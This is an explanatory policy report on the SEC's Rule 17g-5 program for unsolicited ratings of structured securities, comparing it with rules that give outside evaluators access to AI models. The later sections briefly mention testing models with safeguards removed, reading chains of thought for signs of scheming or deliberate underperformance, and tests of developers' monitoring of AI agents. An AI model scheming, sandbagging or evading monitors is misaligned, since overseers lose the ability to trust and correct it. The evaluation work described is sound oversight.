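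Surveillance accounts for about 90% of the hours and 83% of the cost, so the total depends heavily on the assumed half hour of posting a month. The program would cost about $6.3 million a year if posting took ten minutes a month, and about $49 million if it took two hours. The SEC also estimated the number of existing deals, 9,250, by assuming, as it had in 2019, that there are 6.25 existing deals for every new one.

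The SEC's estimate of half an hour seems reasonable for uploading a monthly report on a pool of car loans. It seems low for commercial mortgages, where the trade groups say the posting requirements cover all communications from trustees and servicers about each loan. For a pool of 50 mortgages, half an hour a month is 36 seconds per loan. The SEC also assumed no extra operating or maintenance costs, but the CRE Finance Council, the Mortgage Bankers Association and SIFMA say their members must dedicate staff and technology to the task. These groups gave no estimate of their own, and nobody commented on the SEC's estimates when it invited responses in May 2024.

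Posting surveillance data for a single deal costs an estimated $1,266 a year at the SEC's rate of $211 an hour. Over four years, that comes to about $5,000 for the $400 million car-loan deal, or roughly a thousandth of one percent of its size.

But most of this money pays for sharing data after the sale, when outsiders needed the arranger's files less. Posting the initial data accounts for only about 2% of the estimated hours.

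### Answers in writing

The SEC's estimate does not include the effects of people no longer talking to each other. In a commercial mortgage deal, a servicer collects the payments and works with borrowers in trouble, so it may know why a tenant left a shopping center or whether a hotel owner is likely to default. A rater monitoring the deal might want to phone the servicer for this information.

In the program's early years, Katie Schwarting, a lawyer at Bryan Cave, warned servicers against taking such calls because they would have to transcribe the conversation and post it the same day, even if the call came at 5 p.m., according to HousingWire's *SEC rule reduces CMBS info-sharing with ratings agencies*. She advised them to answer through the shared website and then refer the rater to it. She also warned that if a servicer broke the rule, the issuer could lose the ability to register securities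 with the SEC, sometimes for up to a year.

Daniel Bober of Wells Fargo said phone conversations still took place, but that the process had become "incredibly clunky" and it was hard to keep track of 50 to 70 employees. Another servicer, Bernard Financial Group, did not let its staff speak to raters at all.

The trade groups made the same complaint in 2025. They said legal restrictions often prevent their members from recording calls, so someone has to write up the conversation afterwards. That delay might violate the rule, which requires posting "at the same time". Many members therefore correspond in writing, which the groups say delays the information raters receive.

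Part of this problem comes from a cautious reading of the rule. The SEC had meant it to cover only written information, but the text refers to "all information", and a servicer has little to gain from relying on the narrower reading when a mistake could do its client so much harm. The SEC also wanted some of the shift to writing.

A written answer on a shared website reaches every rater with access, the equal treatment that Duignan praised. It also takes longer than a phone call and may be less frank. Neither the servicers nor the trade groups described a rating that was wrong or late because of this, so the harm is plausible but unmeasured. The harm is probably smaller for car loans, because raters have less reason to ask about any one loan in a pool of thousands of small ones.

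The trade groups also say the restrictions make it harder to get raters' feedback on a proposed deal and "optimize deal terms for market conditions". This may not be entirely bad, because arrangers used such feedback before the crisis to find the smallest cushion against losses that would earn a AAA rating.

### The SEC's case for the program

The SEC justified the expense in its 2024 filing by warning that unsolicited ratings might be "difficult or impossible" without the program. It said this could lead to lower-quality ratings, less transparency and less competition.

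The SEC is probably right about access, at least for new deals. But losing the ability to issue unsolicited ratings matters less if raters rarely issue them. The filing also repeats the SEC's theory of deterrence and supports it only by citing the SEC's 2009 release adopting the rule.

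## What alternatives did regulators weigh, and where does the rule stand now?

On 13 May 2010, three weeks before arrangers had to start posting their data, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to add an amendment by Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, to the financial reform bill. The amendment would have given outside raters a paying customer as well as access to the data. An arranger would still have paid for the first rating of a structured product but would no longer have chosen the rater.

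### A board picks the first rater

A new Credit Rating Agency Board, supervised by the SEC and made up mostly of investors' representatives, would have chosen the rater. Registered raters that wanted the work would have applied to the board, which would have checked whether they had the staff and expertise to do it.

In the $400 million car-loan deal, the bank would have asked the board for a rater. The board could choose a firm by lottery or rotation, but it could not consider which firm the bank preferred. If the board picked Rater B, Rater B could decline and give its reasons, and the board would pick another firm. If Rater B accepted, the bank would pay it a reasonable fee. The bank could then hire Rater A as well, but it could not suppress Rater B's opinion.

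In the invented figures for this deal, an unsolicited rating left Rater B $130,000 worse off. An assignment fee of $150,000 would leave it $20,000 ahead, even if the bank were just as likely to take other business away.

The bank would keep some of its power over Rater B because the amendment covered only the first rating. Arrangers would still choose any further raters, and the five firms that now rate structured products on a significant scale all want that work. An assigned rater would be more independent of the bank than a hired one, but it would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the bank.

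### From a mandate to a study

House and Senate negotiators dropped the amendment. Instead, in section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress ordered the SEC to study the idea and report back within 24 months. The SEC had to examine how an assignment system would set fees, whether it would create moral hazard (here, investors taking less care because they think the government backs a rating), and whether it would raise constitutional problems. It also had to study how to measure a rating's accuracy and how else to pay raters.

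Section 939F then directed the SEC to set up an assignment system by rule, but only as it found "necessary or appropriate" to serve the public interest or protect investors. If the SEC acted, it had to adopt Franken's system unless it found a better one. Congress set no deadline for a rule.

SEC staff published the study on 18 December 2012, about five months late. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the study set out the costs and benefits of an assignment system, a modified version of the Rule 17g-5 program, and other ways of paying raters. It recommended only that the SEC hold a roundtable for supporters and critics to discuss them. The Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* noted that the study made no definitive recommendations. The title page of the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) carries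 a notice that the commissioners had expressed no view on their staff's findings.

### The arguments over assignment

Critics of assignment said a rater would have less reason to do good work if a lottery sent it customers anyway. The amendment addressed this with a yearly evaluation of each rater, which the board could use when assigning later deals.

That answer depends on telling good raters from bad ones, which is difficult for the safest securities. Suppose a careful rater's AAA tranches default at a rate of one in 1,000, and a careless rater's at five in 1,000. If each has rated 200 tranches and defaults are independent, the careful rater has an 82% chance of having no defaults, and the careless one has a 37% chance. Real defaults cluster in crises, so the board might have no useful evidence for a decade and then see every rater's AAA tranches default at once.

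The board could look at downgrades instead, which are more common than defaults, but a rater can improve that record by being slow to downgrade. It could also compare raters with each other, but a rater that knew this might stay close to the consensus rather than give the independent opinion it was assigned to provide. Lower grades such as BBB would give the board more defaults to study, so performance reviews would be possible, but slow and rough.

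A second worry was that investors would treat an assigned rating as a government rating. The amendment required each assigned rating to carry a statement that the government had not approved it. Investors might have ignored the statement, but many already treated ratings as semi-official because the SEC and other regulators wrote them into their rules, so assignment would probably have mostly added to an existing problem.

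The constitutional question arose partly because American courts have often treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment. Supporters could reply that the board would not tell a rater what to conclude, that a rater could refuse a deal, and that anyone else could still publish a rating. An arranger had a stronger complaint because it would have to buy an opinion from a firm it had not chosen. How a court would have ruled is uncertain.

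The trade groups raised the practical objection that an assigned rater might not know the lender or its loans. The board could partly address this by assigning car-loan deals only to raters with a record in car loans. But the more it restricted the list, the more often it would pick the firms that arrangers already hired, and the less it would help newcomers.

Investors' control of the board would not guarantee strict ratings either. An insurer with a seat might prefer raters whose high grades reduced the capital it had to hold. The amendment did not remove this conflict, though it seems weaker than the arranger's because the board would also include investors who wanted an early warning.

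### Other ways to pay for an outside opinion

Reformers had also proposed schemes that did without an assignment board. They differ mainly in who pays the outside rater and who decides that it gets the money:

| Scheme | Who pays the outside rater | Who selects it | Must it rate the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing program | Nobody | The rater volunteers | No |
| Program with looser access conditions | Nobody | The rater volunteers | No |
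| Program with a yearly quota | Nobody | The rater volunteers | No, but it must rate a set number of deals |
| Franken's board | The arranger | The board | Yes, unless it declines |
| Investor-owned rater | The arranger | The arranger, from firms that large investors own | Yes |
| Designation | The arranger, through an administrator | Investors, after the ratings appear | No |
| User pays | Investors that hold the security | Investors | No |

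The second and third rows cover the modifications that raters and trade groups proposed in 2013. Looser conditions would have lowered the cost of looking for a bad deal, but raters still would not have been paid for finding one. The quota required work without providing anyone to pay for it, so raters would have had a reason to meet it as cheaply as possible.

Designation is the alternative closest to the existing program, because it also lets any registered rater see the data and decide whether to publish. The arranger pays a rating fee into a common fund, and the investors who buy the security direct the money to the raters whose work they found useful. This avoids free-riding, since investors allocate the arranger's money rather than spend their own.

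Suppose the bank pays $300,000 into the fund for the car-loan deal, and investors holding 40% of the securities designate Rater B. Rater B would receive $120,000, nearly covering its $130,000 shortfall in this invented example. A rater with no arranger clients was only $30,000 short, so the same payment would leave it $90,000 ahead. Designation might therefore have made unsolicited ratings profitable for a firm like Realpoint.

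But Rater B would have to do the work before knowing whether it would be paid. Only buyers vote, so a rater would get no votes from investors whom its low grade had persuaded to stay away. The remaining buyers might prefer a rater that had praised the deal. Designation would therefore pay for second opinions in general but might pay less for the harsh ones that the SEC most wanted.

An investor-owned rater would have a guaranteed customer, because the arranger would need a rating from one of these firms as well as one from an agency of its choice. If there were several investor-owned firms, arrangers could still pick the most lenient. Under the user-pays scheme, auditors would check that any investor holding a rated security had paid for the rating. This would stop free-riding by forcing investors to pay, but it would require policing thousands of them, including some who say they never rely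 on ratings.

None of these schemes was tried in the structured finance market, so there is much less evidence for them than against the program. The program's record shows that access without payment produced almost no ratings, but regulators cannot infer from it which way of paying would have produced accurate ones.

### Assignment drops off the agenda

The May 2013 roundtable had separate panels on the program, assignment, and other ways of paying raters, but the SEC proposed none of these three courses afterwards. It left assignment out of its main package of Dodd-Frank rules on raters, adopted in August 2014.

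The package instead dealt with conflicts of interest inside the rating agency, for example by barring analysts who determine ratings from taking part in sales and marketing. This may protect an analyst from a colleague who wants to please a client, but it does not change who the client is, and the managers above both of them still know which banks bring in the most money.

The SEC revisited the program in August 2019, when it made the exemption for foreign deals permanent. It had received only three comment letters on the proposal, all in favor. The SEC kept the program for other deals but directed its staff to "further evaluate the effectiveness" of the program for those deals. It set no deadline and did not promise to publish the results.

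Jessica Kane, who headed the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, addressed the question in a February 2020 speech at SFVegas, a securitization industry conference. GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5* described her remarks as a hint that the SEC could re-evaluate the rule. The remarks were not a proposal, and no published staff evaluation is known to have followed. The SEC did not cite one when it defended the program in 2024, though that would have been an obvious place to do so.

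In 2020 the SEC's Fixed Income Market Structure Advisory Committee, a panel of bond market professionals, also suggested that the SEC explore fuller disclosure by raters about their models, fuller disclosure by issuers, and a way for bondholders to vote on the rater an issuer had chosen. None of these measures would have funded unsolicited ratings. A vote would give investors some influence over a company that borrows repeatedly, but it suits structured finance less well. A new trust has no bondholders until the arranger has sold the deal, and by then they have already relied on the rating.

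### The request to delete the posting requirements

On 12 November 2025 the CRE Finance Council (CREFC), the Mortgage Bankers Association and SIFMA petitioned the SEC to delete the posting requirements for both initial ratings and surveillance.

They mainly argue that fifteen years of posting produced no unsolicited ratings that they know of, while costing their members money and slowing conversations with raters. They add that deleting the requirements would serve the law Congress passed in 2006 to promote accountability, transparency and competition among raters, because raters would receive information sooner.

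In their petition, the CRE Finance Council, Mortgage Bankers Association and SIFMA say other safeguards would remain. Raters would still have to register with the SEC, disclose their conflicts of interest and have procedures to manage them, keep sales staff away from ratings, and publish data on how their ratings performed. The groups add that the SEC once called the structured finance conflict a "subset of the broader conflict" in issuer-paid ratings, which these safeguards already cover.

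The groups say these safeguards have been effective but offer no evidence. Registration and published performance data were already in place when S&P returned to fusion deals in 2012 with higher ratings than its rivals, though the ban on mixing sales and ratings came later. Safeguards adequate for corporate bonds might also be too weak for structured finance, where, as Coffee pointed out, a few banks held unusual power over raters.

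If the SEC followed the petition to the letter, hired raters would still list their deals, and outside raters would still certify that they meant to rate a tenth of the securities they examined. But the outside raters would find little on the bank's website except the certificates from firms that had checked the loans. The SEC would probably have to either remove the rest of the program too or keep more of it than the groups want.

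### What repeal would give up

The groups call the posting requirements "a burden with no corresponding benefit". That is fair with respect to unsolicited ratings, but the groups' petition does not mention the equal treatment of hired raters, which Kevin Duignan praised. Two hired raters could write equal treatment into their contracts with the arranger, but a rater competing for the job may not want to insist on it.

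Keeping the option open also has some value, because the data would already be available if another investor-paid rater like Realpoint appeared or if Congress created a payer. But no one is close to using the option, which weakens this argument. In August 2026 the SEC refused to register Egan-Jones for asset-backed securities, which removed the most obvious candidate, at least for now.

A narrower change, dropping only the surveillance promise, would meet many of the complaints. It would remove most of the cost the SEC has estimated and the awkward rules about servicers' phone calls. Outsiders could still study a deal before the sale, when the data is hardest to get elsewhere. The main drawback is that an outsider that published a rating would have to buy performance data to keep the rating current, and vendors may not cover every kind of deal.

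The SEC could also settle the uncertainty about phone calls without deleting anything. It could state in the rule that the requirements cover only written information, as it originally intended, or give arrangers a day or two to post a summary of a call. Either change would weaken outsiders' access a little, since an arranger could say more by phone and write less down. This seems a small loss, because outsiders have seldom used the access to publish ratings.

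The petition's evidence also comes from one part of the market. *SEC Asked to Rescind Disclosures for Unsolicited Ratings* (Ivey, 2025) reported that the groups said the requirements had hurt commercial mortgage securities. Their request would remove the requirements for car loans, credit cards and every other structured product too. Those markets seem to lack unsolicited ratings as well, but the burden may be lighter there.

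### No decision by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no known SEC reply to the petition and no known proposal to change the posting requirements, so arrangers must still post their data.

The SEC sends each petition to the relevant division for a recommendation and notifies the petitioners if it takes any action. In June 2026, the SEC's public list showed no comments on this petition and no reply to it. Several other petitions from about the same time had comments, and for another the list showed a letter from an SEC official to the petitioner. So no one, including investors and the raters the program was meant to help, appeared to have defended the program there.

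CREFC has also pressed its case through a separate review. In September 2025 the SEC asked for comments on whether to change the loan-level data that issuers of registered home mortgage securities must disclose, and whether to revise its definition of an asset-backed security. The SEC's *Concept Release* (2025) says the aim is to widen access to the market for registered deals. Its stated subject is disclosure under Regulation AB, which is separate from the rules on raters.

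CREFC nevertheless asked in its written response for the posting requirements to be removed, and repeated the request when it met the SEC's Office of Structured Finance in March 2026. CREFC (2026) said that registered deals had fallen from 65% of privately issued commercial mortgage securities in 2014 to 29% in 2024, and blamed regulatory costs for discouraging registration. The posting requirements are unlikely to be a cause, since they also apply to unregistered deals sold privately to American institutions.

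The review could still affect outside raters indirectly. If it brings more deals into the registered market, critics will have more public prospectuses to quote. If it cuts the loan data that registered issuers must publish, outsiders will depend more on the arrangers' private websites, and the petition would remove most of what those websites contain.

Inside Mortgage Finance reported that by July 2026 the SEC was working on a proposal to encourage registered issuance. CREFC's *Administration Posts Updated Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026) said that the federal regulatory agenda set a target of October 2026, and that the proposal should take account of the industry's comments. The SEC appears to have missed that target. In mid-November its rulemaking index still listed the 2025 concept release but no proposed rule on asset-backed securities or rating agencies.

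## Which rules give outside evaluators access to AI models?

As of December 2026, the closest AI counterpart to the Rule 17g-5 program is one paragraph of a voluntary European code. It gives outsiders free access to the most advanced AI models, but only after they are on the market. American states have mostly chosen to rely on auditors that the developer hires.

External evaluators, organizations outside an AI developer that test its models, have a problem similar to Rater B's. Anyone can question a released chatbot, but it has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block certain answers. If it refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator learns that the safeguards held that time, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. To find that out, the evaluator needs a version with fewer safeguards. It also helps to see the "chain of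 thought", the working that many models write out before they answer.

A rule can require a developer to admit evaluators it didn't ask for, which puts them in Rater B's position, or to commission an audit, which puts the auditor in Rater A's. Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that any of them will test anything. A required audit ensures that a check takes place, but the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor.

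### Free access after release

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also comply by other means. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies, and the chairs who led its drafting assumed between 5 and 15.

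By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

The open route is in Measure 3.5 of the chapter, whose full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Once a model is on the market, its developer must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to:

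- the most capable version on the market, with regard to the risk in question
- that version's chains of thought, if available
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and its chains of thought if available.

"Free" presumably means free of charge. It does not mean that anyone pays the evaluators for their time.

An arranger in the Rule 17g-5 program has no say over which registered raters use its website, whereas evaluators under the Code apply to the developer, which writes the criteria, must publish them, and decides who meets them. The Code's glossary does not define "adequate", so a developer could admit three evaluators and argue that three was enough. A developer may also set stricter criteria for the model version with the fewest safeguards, which outsiders can least easily study without help.

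A developer need not give outsiders access to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Suppose a company releases a smaller, cheaper model that scores no higher than its predecessor on the relevant tests. The exemption applies if the company foresees no materially different danger and knows of no other reason to think the risk is greater.

The Code gives evaluators more freedom to publish than the program does. Unlike Rater B, which must keep the loan tape confidential, an evaluator under Measure 3.5 can publish its findings if it follows the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, for example if publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

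Developers also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing confidential user data. A developer therefore could not sue such an evaluator or close its account over an embarrassing result. But the promise does not clearly cover commercial retaliation, such as declining to hire the evaluator for the next model. Arrangers can retaliate against raters in the same way.

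The timing is worse than the program's, because an evaluator using Measure 3.5 has no right to see a model before its release. Its findings come too late to influence the release decision, but they can still matter because a developer can add safeguards to a model or withdraw it, whereas a bank cannot easily take back securities it has sold.

### Evaluators the developer appoints

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires the developer to commission qualified independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to its own testing. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too. A developer is also excused if it searches early and still cannot appoint anyone suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the model is safe enough.

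Appointed evaluators are entitled to considerably more than uninvited ones. Where appropriate, they get access to the model's internal workings, including its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). The developer must also provide relevant information about training data and past test results, engineering support, enough computing power and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests. The Code does not specify who pays the evaluators' fees, though a company that appoints an evaluator would normally pay them.

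An evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but it is unclear how large a fee would amount to dependence. Rule 17g-5 addresses a similar problem with a 10% limit on revenue from a single client. The Code has no such figure, and in June 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, was still asking experts what independence and qualifications to require of evaluators. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) set a tentative date of 15 July for a workshop on the question.

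The Code makes it harder for a developer to hide an unfavourable opinion, as arrangers did when they shopped for ratings. The developer must give the AI Office any available reports from the evaluators it used, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explain why it chose those evaluators. It has to publish only a summary of its own report, with commercially sensitive material removed if it wishes, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

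### Is anyone using the European access?

There is no known published count of the evaluators that developers have admitted under Measure 3.5, and one may be slow to appear. Developers must describe to the AI Office the access they gave to evaluators they appointed, but not the access they gave to uninvited ones. The AI Office could ask how many evaluators were admitted, much as the SEC could add up the raters' certifications.

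Most of the available evidence concerns testing before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's terms for appointed evaluators. OpenAI says it gave several outside organizations direct access to a model's chain of thought, which let them look for signs that it was scheming or deliberately underperforming on tests. These organizations had deeper access than the public gets, but they were working with OpenAI on its own safety testing.

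An older OpenAI scheme, *Early access for safety testing* (December 2024), came closer to open access by inviting safety researchers to apply to test the company's next models before release. It was more generous on timing than Measure 3.5, but OpenAI could withdraw the offer.

The enforcement record is also only four months long, because the Commission could not use its powers over these models until 2 August 2026. Those powers include demanding access for itself, which is different from access for outside evaluators. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access voluntarily, while officials were still pressing Anthropic about its Mythos model. A regulator that can examine a model directly has less need of volunteer evaluators, though it might not publish what it finds.

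### Illinois: an auditor every year

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in the summer of 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer (broadly, a big company that makes the most advanced models) must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar laws on AI safety disclosures, but neither requires an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

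According to DLA Piper (2026), the developer itself retains the auditor, so the act resembles the issuer-pays model in that the party being evaluated chooses its evaluator. But the act does include safeguards. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions detailed requirements for the auditor's competence and for screening out conflicts of interest, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes limits on the auditor's financial ties to the developer. Any such limit must exempt the fee for the audit itself, because otherwise nobody could do the work.

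The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the act's framework requirements (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), which is a narrower task than "AI safety audit" suggests. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If a framework promised to test whether each new model can help someone build a biological weapon, the auditor would check that the company ran the test and acted on the result. The auditor might assess whether the test was hard enough to reveal the danger only if the framework requirements cover that, whereas a credit rating expresses a view on the security itself.

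The Illinois act includes requirements on access to information, so the auditor will probably see a great deal inside the company. The act also has rules on publishing the audit results, but it exempts some related information from the state's freedom of information law (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Outside testing of the models remains optional in Illinois. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the model's risks, but it can comply by reporting that it used none.

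### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California instead set standards for auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, and neither gives outsiders a right to see a model.

SB 813 creates a state label, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and application procedures. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire such an organization or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator McNerney, whose bill it was, calls the framework voluntary.

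A developer may still want an audit because it could help in a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This may also give the developer a reason to look for an agreeable auditor.

SB 813 explicitly allows a designated organization to accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. A strict auditor would therefore still be paid, unlike many strict raters before the financial crisis. However, a client that disliked the result could hire a different auditor the next year.

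The organizations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes in their funding that affect their independence. They don't have to report what they found at any particular company.

The companion law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate the auditor and remove it from the registry. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited.

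According to the legislature's summaries, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit, along with a general ban on relationships that would impair the auditor's independence. An auditor could presumably start negotiating for a job with its client once it had delivered the report.

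The registry probably does not affect someone who tests a chatbot uninvited and publishes the results. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, ordinary independent research is not a covered audit.

### Promises by the developers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed, among other things, that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

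An evaluator working inside an AI company could learn things that no website of posted files would reveal, and might hear the equivalent of an arranger's private conversations with its raters. But these are the companies' own commitments, and no statute gives an uninvited evaluator a right to a place. The value of the arrangement depends on terms that each company can set or change, above all who picks the evaluators and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

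On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, Trump presented it as a way for the companies to "self-police". The accord includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The auditor works for the company, much as a financial auditor does, so the accord belongs with commissioned audits.

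### How Europe lets researchers into social media platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. Article 40 also requires them to give data to researchers they did not choose.

A researcher who wants a platform's internal data applies to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European base. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they will keep the data secure. The study must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the platform's measures against them. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask the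 regulator to change the order if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to make the change.

The SEC kept academics out of the program partly because it could not inspect universities. The EU instead has regulators vet each research project. Researchers approved there must also promise to make their results public free of charge, while Rater B may sell its conclusions to subscribers.

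This route to internal data opened only on 29 October 2025, so most of the early record concerns a simpler right in the same article to access data that is already public on the platform. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers the access they were owed.

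The program had the opposite problem, because arrangers posted files that hardly anyone opened. The comparison is loose, since public posts are easier to study than a mortgage deal and academics advance their careers by publishing. Still, it shows that a legal right of access can attract users, and that a company with something to lose may resist them.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Who selects them | Who pays for the work | What they may see | Must anyone evaluate? | Are results public? |
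|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program | Non-hired registered raters | Nobody; they certify | Nobody | Written information given to hired raters | No, but the ten-percent condition applies | If the rater publishes |
| EU Code, after release | Independent evaluators who apply | The developer, using published criteria | Nobody | Released model, chains of thought, version with fewest safeguards | No | If the evaluator publishes |
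| EU Code, before release | Appointed independent evaluators | The developer | Not specified | Also internal workings and training information, where appropriate | Yes, with two exceptions | Partly, in a summary |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | A hired auditor | The developer | The developer | Information needed to check compliance | Yes, every year | Yes, under the act's rules |
| California SB 813 | Nobody gains a right | The client; the state designates organizations | The client may pay | Whatever the client agrees to | No | Methods, but not necessarily findings |
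| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Nobody gains a right | The client, from registered auditors | Usually the client | Whatever the client agrees to | No | The report goes to the client |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Not set by law | Not set by law | Not set by law | Only by the companies' promise | Not set by law |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Not set by law | Not set by law | Not set by law | Only by the companies' promise | Not set by law |
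| Digital Services Act, internal data | Vetted researchers | A national regulator | The researchers' funders | Platform data needed for an approved study | No | Yes |

None of the AI rules gives an uninvited evaluator the right to examine a model before its release, when a warning could still stop or delay the release. The Rule 17g-5 program did give outsiders that kind of early access.

Unlike the Code, the Digital Services Act also has someone other than the company decide who gets access. The AI Office could move the Code in that direction without new legislation by making its requirements for evaluators specific enough that a developer would have little room to reject a qualified applicant. However, the June 2026 consultation was mainly about evaluators that developers engage.

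## Would AI evaluators use access that raters did not?

AI evaluators would probably use a right of access more than raters did, because outsiders already test AI models without an invitation, and donors and governments pay for much of that work. It is less certain that evaluators would learn enough from the access. Leading evaluators now want to watch how a company trains and uses its models. The European Code's post-release access doesn't allow that, so they still need the company's goodwill.

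*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. It also mentions projects that grade developers' published safety policies, such as AI Lab Watch, SaferAI Ratings and the AI Safety Index. These grades are close to unsolicited ratings, and outsiders produced them before any rule gave them special access. This is good evidence that outsiders will volunteer to evaluate AI developers, though testing a model with its safeguards removed is harder than grading a policy document.

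### Donors in place of clients

Rater B had free data but nobody to pay for its work on the car-loan deal. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems, has donors to pay for its work. It lists foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) among its supporters and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

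AISI is a government body with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, depends mainly on donations. Its *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 and a separate $600,000 for computing that July.

No evaluator is known to publish the price of an evaluation, but the staff time on three projects from 2026 gives a rough idea. The costs below assume that each person works full time and costs $300,000 a year, a figure chosen for illustration:

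| Project | People and time | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents | 1 person, 3 weeks | about $17,000 |
| METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring | 2 people, 3 weeks | about $35,000 |
| Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | $600,000 |

These figures leave out computing and preparation, but a tenth of METR's new commitments would pay the staff for about 12 projects the size of Apollo's pilot, or about 200 the size of the test at OpenAI. METR could therefore afford some uninvited work if its donors wanted it.

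Computing can also be expensive, because developers normally charge for each token, or fragment of text, that a model reads or writes. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. The Code's free access would presumably give uninvited evaluators free tokens too, without their having to ask for a favour.

Brundage and colleagues describe current AI assessments as one-off snapshots, so evaluators also avoid most of the cost of surveillance. But a snapshot goes out of date quickly when a developer changes its model.

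Donations don't suit every evaluator. Apollo Research (2024), which tests models for deception, said in December that it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments and that its leaders spent a lot of time on fundraising. It had received grants, including about $2.2 million from Open Philanthropy for general support (*Apollo Research General Support*).

In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It said demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It raised money from investors and set up a team to build software for monitoring AI agents, to be offered first to companies at the frontier of developing or using those agents. Realpoint made a similar move when it turned from subscribers to arrangers. Unlike Realpoint, however, Apollo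 has kept some philanthropic funding and given a board seat to an independent director who may put the mission first.

### What an evaluator can still lose

Work on AI auditing has drawn on research about raters. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), on the design of AI audits, cites research on whether it matters who pays for bond ratings. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) cites Jessica Kane's speech on the SEC's regulation of raters. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take money from, or sell services to, the developers they evaluate. But their simulation mainly tests whether to keep a benchmark's contents secret, so it provides little evidence about these conflicts.

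As far as is known, none of these works uses the record of the Rule 17g-5 program to predict whether AI evaluators would use a right of access. Extending the analogy to them is an inference from the causes of the program's disuse.

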